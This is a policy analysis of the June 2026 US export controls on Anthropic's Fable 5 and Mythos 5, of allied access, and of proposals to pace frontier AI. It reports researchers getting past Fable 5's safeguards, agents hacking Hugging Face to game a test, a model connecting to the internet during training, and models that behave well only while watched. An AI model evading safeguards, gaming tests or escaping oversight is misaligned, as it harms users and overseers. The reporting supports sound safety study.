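At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

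The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, so foreign partners could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

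Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the directive denied allies an American model because of a skill also found in a model they could download from China. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, though it reports that American government testers also considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone who had bypassed the filters once might find a way to do more.

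| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal dispute matters to allies because almost all of them use American AI over the internet. If each reply to a foreign user counts as an export, the Commerce Department can require a licence for any such reply.

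Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skill gave some basis for this concern, but the firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to cover every foreigner.

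Companies had also relied for years on the department's advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told them that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

The government's best reply is that access to a model could slowly transfer the technology itself through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rules exclude the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison is less persuasive if distillation works much better than reverse engineering, and American officials say that Chinese companies already use distillation successfully.

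Members of Congress also questioned how the department had reached its decision. A letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked what the factual basis was and whether the department had consulted other agencies, as the law required. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

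### The "trusted partners" idea at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, when the directive was three days old. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with Lutnick. They considered a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

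President Emmanuel Macron said he had pushed for access, Newsday (2026) reported. The French government worried that allies without the models would struggle to protect their energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. But Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* also quotes Macron calling for rules to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes and dangerous individuals. He and Trump therefore agreed that some governments should not have the technology, but they disagreed about whether France should have it.

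German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further and said the technology's potential should be available to all countries. Other allied officials appealed to American self-interest. Sources told The National (2026) that if Washington didn't want China to catch up, it should set up trusted partners "to exchange innovations".

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on the last day. The G7 Research Group describes this as the first time founders and chief executives of AI companies had attended such a session with the leaders. The three company heads seemed to support fair access for other countries, according to Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), which is unsurprising because those countries are also their customers.

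G7 leaders promised closer coordination in a joint statement. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The partner scheme remained under discussion.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The phrase was the same as at Evian, but these partners were all in the United States. The more than 100 partners included many of the country's largest companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) adds that government agencies were among them.

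The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and its partners, so a French engineer at one of the chosen American companies could use Mythos 5 even though a hospital in France had no access to it.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had given the government the partners' names. The government was now influencing access to the leading models of two companies, though it had used export controls against only one of them.

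On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

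Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass their safeguards, and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

The Trump administration and Anthropic had already clashed in February, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it resisted use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, recount the dispute and the lawsuits that followed. Observers abroad could not easily tell how much the June directive stemmed from a security assessment and how much from this dispute.

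### Safety work caught by the controls

The European Union wanted Mythos to study its implications, and Glasswing partners wanted to use it to find and repair flaws. Both needed access to the hacking capability that the American government was trying to guard, so the government could not withhold that capability from foreigners in general without also stopping this work.

Before the launch, Britain's AISI had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Three days after the launch, the directive barred all foreigners, including British citizens, from using the model.

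The directive caused only some of the delay for the European Union. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access in late May, but the two spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model. The American restrictions complicated those negotiations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

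AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Its director told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had the model at its release. Later in September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official explaining that "they're American companies". The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

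Excluding allied testers can also disadvantage the United States. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that AISI had recently published findings on unauthorised behaviour by agents using Mythos 5. American officials and companies can use such findings too, and a second team may notice what the first one missed.

### Access by country, organisation, use or testing

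A government that wants to share a powerful model with friends has four main ways to limit access, and can combine them.

| Limit | Example | Advantage for allies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The tiers of January 2025 | Companies can predict what they may buy | Treats careful and careless organisations in a country alike |
| Organisation | Project Glasswing | Defenders of critical systems get the full model | Somebody has to vet every applicant |
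| Use | Fable 5's filters | Nearly everyone gets most of the model | Blocks some legitimate security work |
| Testing only | ENISA and AISI | Governments can judge the danger for themselves | Hospitals and power companies can't use the model to fix their systems |

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants priority AI access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that she thinks the administration should never have withheld Mythos from them. These countries already share secrets, so their governments have some practice protecting one another's information. But limiting priority to the Five Eyes would leave out France, Germany and Japan, which also have power grids to protect. It would also favor a company in Sydney with poor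 security over one in Tokyo with good security.

**Organisation.** Vetting each organisation avoids that problem but is slow. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing planned for about 200, at most about 0.1% of them. But it chose organisations whose software many others rely on, so one repair could protect many people outside the partner organisations.

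Fable 5's filters are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs for signs of dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to block some probably harmless requests, so that a user who narrowly gets past them still can't get the most dangerous help. It admits that probably no developer can make a model impossible to trick. Filters apply equally to French and American users, which makes them attractive for a model sold around the world. They are less helpful to professional defenders, because they often block searches for unknown flaws.

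With access to a model only for testing, an agency such as ENISA can learn what the model can do and warn others, while few people handle it. But if ENISA finds that Mythos 5 could break into a certain kind of hospital system, someone still has to search the hospitals' own systems for flaws.

India's experience shows a drawback of any arrangement where an American company keeps the weights. The Indian government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, recently received access to Mythos, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. It has kept its experiments small because it does not want to send large amounts of sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. Running the weights on Indian computers would remove this worry, but then Anthropic and the US government could not withdraw access. A protected data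 centre inside an allied country might be a compromise, though the ally would still have to trust the company that ran it.

The most sensible way to share models with unusual hacking skill seems to be to vet organisations and then limit what each may do with the model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works roughly this way, giving approved organisations stronger abilities for particular defensive tasks. Vetting could take nationality into account, but nationality is weak evidence of how well an organisation protects its accounts.

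### The American security case

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit security flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Each additional user adds an account that a Chinese or Russian intelligence service might steal or misuse. American officials have less power to inspect a foreign company or punish its staff than an American one. They can reasonably want to test a new model themselves before any foreign government sees it, particularly when they don't yet know what it can do.

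A ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would also be easy to evade, because people can disguise their location or work through a company elsewhere. This is a reason for strict checks in every country, but it doesn't explain why a vetted hospital in Canada should lose access when a vetted one in Ohio gets it back.

Another possible motive is to gain an advantage in offensive hacking, which has little to do with preventing accidents or crime. According to The Indian Express, the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A government that uses a model to break into foreign networks benefits from having it first, and might lose access when foreign defenders repair their software. Nothing public shows that this influenced the directive, but allied officials could hardly ignore the possibility.

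### The allies' complaint about dependence

Allies also object that they can't make plans that depend on access one American official can end on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic said the recalled model had reached hundreds of millions of people. A European company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for more than two weeks because of a decision its own government had no part in.

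Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wants partners to help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". An Axios article republished by Ya Libnan also reports that in late June the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI and critical minerals. The United States was thus asking Europe to help supply the AI industry while restricting Europeans' use of the industry's best products.

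The European Commission plans to discuss frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity with the United States, but insists that it will not negotiate over European laws. Trump blames Europe's position on a loss of entrepreneurial spirit.

American policy is also hard for outsiders to understand. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Trump's June order on voluntary reviews told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skill. The administration reportedly finished the framework for the reviews in early August but kept it private, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An ally that wants to qualify for access therefore can't look up the requirements.

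Some governments have concluded that they need more technology of their own. Narayan has argued that Britain must develop more if it wants a greater say over AI. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says governments will work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from such a change, but the reasoning is plausible. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could also help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. That would defeat the purpose of the American export programme.

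Most allies would need years to build a rival to Mythos, if they could build one at all. In the near term, they are more likely to combine American models with open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off.

### How long exclusion lasts

Open-weight models also limit what the United States can achieve by excluding anyone. If they trail Mythos 5, which was released on 9 June, by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured on its hacking tests, a comparable model might become available for anyone to download between early October 2026 and early January 2027. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

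Critics of the controls conclude that exclusion achieves little. Supporters can reply that even a few months give people time to repair software, but that is also a reason to give allied defenders access quickly. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after its release, which would use up 43% to 75% of a head start of 4 to 7 months. An ally that has to wait for an open-weight equivalent gets no head start, because criminals can download it on the same day.

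Allies could remain behind even if their exclusion from any particular model is temporary. By the time an ally can download something as good as Mythos 5, American organisations may have been using a better model for months.

### Access in early December 2026

Allies now have more access than in June, but it varies by country and model version. ENISA has been testing Mythos 5 since September. Britain regained access to new models for safety tests in October, and India's emergency team is running small experiments. Each arrangement came out of separate talks.

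American public agencies have moved from tests to regular use. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted security teams in the US public sector could use the newer Mythos 5.2 through a government section of Amazon's cloud. Some participants in the earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic did not say how serious these flaws were or how many the participants had repaired. It expects checking and repairing flaws to become the bottleneck.

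American policy could change again in either direction. Trahan thinks the administration may become more open to AI legislation now that Democrats have won a majority in Congress. When the Commerce Department lifted the June controls, it kept the power to withdraw foreign access.

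## When the safety question is how capable AI should become

Licences and vetting limit who may use a powerful model. They offer little protection if the model might escape its developer's control, because that danger doesn't depend on who the customers are. An obvious precaution is not to build such a model until somebody knows how to control it. That would limit capability, so officials who have agreed to discuss safety but not capability cannot propose it.

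Campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an annual cap on the most powerful AI and an international body like the one for nuclear energy, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies argued for limits or a slower pace, but the American and Chinese governments did not.

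### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks from their models. Many such thresholds are capability thresholds, which name an ability that obliges the developer to strengthen its safeguards or stop. They work roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a person with little training real help with a biological weapon.
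2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. If a model has the ability, the company applies stronger safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection for its weights.
4. If no safeguard is good enough, the company does not develop or release the model.

Under this system, a company may build a model as capable as it likes, provided that its safeguards keep up. Developers can therefore accept thresholds without agreeing to slow down. One of the sixteen companies, Zhipu AI, is Chinese.

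The weakness is that each company chose its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, and a company that stops may lose customers to one that carries on. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models connected to the internet during training because network filters failed, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to Infobae. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI describes the pause as a real competitive disadvantage and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

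Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a dilemma in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Most of the proposals of 2026 are attempts to escape this dilemma.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had been trying to score higher on a hacking test.

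The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

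On 30 November Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Much of the outline concerns safety checks. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

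Amodei's limit on pace would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait would slow the process by which each model speeds up work on its successor, and give testers time to find a fault before it carries over to the next model. It would not limit how capable a model may become.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version, with a trial wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although smaller experiments continue. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

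A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. They think people could be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A company would also have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. Infobae points out that the proposal has no number, deadline or arbiter, and gives the government no role.

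| Proposal | What it would limit | When developers could go further | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Nothing yet; it asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible | – | – |
| Amodei, 30 November | Use of a much stronger new model to build the next | After perhaps 60 to 90 days | The US government, under a new law |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | How far AI exceeds human ability | When safeguards are good enough | Not stated |

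Critics doubt that these companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Infobae observes that a company loses business if it slows down alone, but need not if its competitors slow down too. Anthropic says that it leads in order to set a good example, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that leading also induces other companies to race.

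The proposals could benefit the companies and still reduce the risk. Karpf's objection mainly supports having a government set the rules, and by November Amodei was asking for that too. The companies may also be unable to cooperate without government help. Six days after the September essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to restrict improvements to their products.

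### Perplexity as a yardstick

A common limit on capability requires an agreed way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman adopted it as the most promising basis for shared standards, alongside other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

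(1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

If a model assigns four words in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.83 equally likely words each time. A model that assigned every word in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

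Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.04 for the example. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. These small changes accompanied very large gains in ability, so negotiators would have to set a limit precisely.

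Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities appear mainly when models get better at prediction, and expects more of them at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone for moving past the limit could be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not settle on a milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

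Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because models predict tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, a second model might split each of the four words into two tokens and give the whole passage the same probability, 1/64. Its perplexity per token would be the eighth root of 64, or about 1.68, although its predictions were no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's.

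Companies could correct for this by scoring every model on the same text and dividing each score by the number of characters. But they would need a text that no model had seen in training, because a model can predict a memorised passage almost perfectly.

Mint's *Explained* lists other drawbacks that Pachocki acknowledged. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. Negotiators would then have to set each new limit closer to the last without knowing what the minimum is.

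### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss by itself is a poor limit.

The main problem is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as programming and the developer rewards good results. This can make it far more capable without changing the loss from the first stage. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

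| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, even though their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

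Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure if a limit depends on it. A company near the limit could, for example, make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at anything else.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the practice tasks have flaws, a model can learn to chase high scores instead of doing what its developers want. A limit on loss might therefore produce models that are less capable at prediction but harder to trust. In Anthropic's tests, models with more first-stage training tended to misbehave less. The automated misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the larger ones may behave better only during tests.

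The table is persuasive evidence against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki never proposed. Pachocki had admitted that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and wanted to combine it with other measurements. Perplexity may still be useful as one of several warnings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a researcher at METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, thought it a much better guide than computing power alone.

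Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures:

- tests of finished models,
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring,
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up research,
- outside auditors inside the companies,
- a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

These would catch much of what perplexity misses, but they require more judgement and more access to a company's secrets, which makes them harder to use between rival countries.

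### How governments answered

Trump refused a slowdown. He said "whoever wins AI wins" during this debate, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The US government has been more open to checks on AI than to a slowdown. Its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, as Amodei notes with approval.

China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. Alberto reports that the Chinese side also dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

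Chinese critics had some grounds for suspicion, since a Chinese official could reasonably read the plan as a request to accept second place. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, so that they have room to slow down.

The two governments rejected a slowdown for nearly opposite reasons. Trump feared that it would make the United States lose its lead, while Chinese commentators feared that it would make the American lead permanent. The "super intelligence" dialogue that the two presidents set up in September doesn't commit either government to slowing down.

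### What checking a limit would take

A limit that nobody can check would do little to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each government would suspect the other of racing in secret. An example with invented scores shows how good the checks would need to be.

Suppose two countries get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 point each if both race. A country that races in secret while the other slows down gets 4 points, and the other gets 0. Without inspections, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

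Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the other country then races too, so the cheat gets 1 point instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3q points on average, which is less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement if q is more than one third. Even fairly weak inspections would therefore be enough to make cheating the worse choice.

But if successful cheating is worth 10 points instead of 4, inspectors have to catch cheats more than about 78% of the time. A president who believes the winner of the AI race wins everything will therefore want very thorough inspections of the other country, or no agreement at all.

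Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect, because training a large model takes many chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training runs at 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29 days for a data centre with 100,000 such chips, or 289 days for one with 10,000. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can work out the largest model it could have trained since their last visit.

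Choosing a compute threshold is difficult. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much recent progress came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss highly capable models. Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

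At that level, a site with only 10,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch. The limit would also need to fall over time. The British government estimated in 2023 that better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given model each year. If that continues, after three years a fixed limit would allow a model that once required eight times the limit.

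Inspectors could get more relevant evidence by measuring the models themselves or watching how companies use them, but this would also reveal more about the capabilities that each government wants to guard.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would need | What they could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A count of chips and records of their use | How much computing power the country has for AI |
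| Perplexity | Supervised tests of the model on agreed text | How good the developer's training methods are |
| Performance on capability tests | Access to unreleased models | What those models can do, including hacking |
| Use of new models for research | Internal records and interviews with staff | What the researchers are working on and how |

Inspectors who know both a model's perplexity and how much computing power its developer used can estimate how efficient the developer's methods are, even if each figure looks harmless alone. That estimate may be the most valuable thing for a rival with fewer chips to know.

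Anthropic faced this problem even with friendly inspectors. It gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic then removed much of the detail from the published version. McCandlish said that explaining exactly what caused the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. An American government would be unlikely to show Chinese inspectors details that Anthropic considered too risky to publish.

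Inspectors could instead report only whether a company had kept within the limit. Each country could also use its own inspectors, though its rival would have to trust them. Chips that can prove how their owners used them, without revealing anything else, would help check compliance with limits on computing power. They would be less useful for checking a 60-day wait, because the same chips can run a model for customers one day and for researchers the next.

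### Whether pace belongs on a safety agenda

People who want governments to discuss pace argue that a safety agenda without it leaves out the measure most likely to prevent the worst outcome. OpenAI itself says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If this continues, governments could share their testing practices and every incident report, and still end up with systems that nobody can control. Incident reports help after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if an AI system has permanently escaped human control.

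Amodei's reasoning suggests that the United States can't solve this alone. He hopes to gain a year or two, but writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about six or seven months. On those figures, democracies could gain the time Amodei wants only if China slowed down too.

One reason to leave the pace of AI development out of the talks is that including it could jeopardize agreement on other issues. The incident channel requires very little of either country, and both presidents accepted it. A limit on development would affect military power and economic growth, and would probably require inspections of each country's most secret projects. If officials made the small agreements depend on the large one, they could lose both. American delegates who proposed a limit would also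 strengthen the suspicion that safety talks are a way to hold China back.

The other fear is that a slowdown would let China take the lead. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans would lose six months, nearly all of their lead.

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies probably would too, because they train on the outputs of American models, copy proven American methods and read American research. Without this help, China would be about 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. China is also short of chips, and each further step in capability takes several times more computing power. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead in a slowdown but probably not all of it, which strengthens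 the case for American rules that don't depend on an agreement with China.

This forecast is about something no country has tried, and it would be wrong if Chinese researchers began making the important discoveries themselves. It is also most reassuring about delays in releasing finished models. Such delays deprive Chinese companies of models to copy, but they don't slow progress inside American companies, where a dangerous model might first get out of control.

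A larger lead might not make a slowdown more acceptable either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be before it slowed down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies Qian examined seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better. If no lead is ever enough, people can always argue that the United States must get further ahead before it slows down.

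Leaving the pace of AI development off the agenda matters more for some dangers than for others. Governments can do a good deal about terrorists and criminals through safeguards, testing and warnings, even if they never discuss pace. But with loss of control, nobody yet knows whether safeguards will keep up with the models. An official who lists loss of control as a topic but forbids any mention of pace has ruled out one of the main remedies before the talks begin.

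The July letter suggests a more modest agenda item. Technical experts from both countries could study how to measure AI progress and how to verify compliance with a limit, even if their governments hadn't agreed to one. They could begin with public models and published methods, so neither side would reveal much. Chinese officials might still suspect that the limit was meant for them, and American officials might worry that the study would make a slowdown harder to refuse. But the tools would take time to develop, so if governments waited until they wanted a limit, they would have no way to verify compliance.
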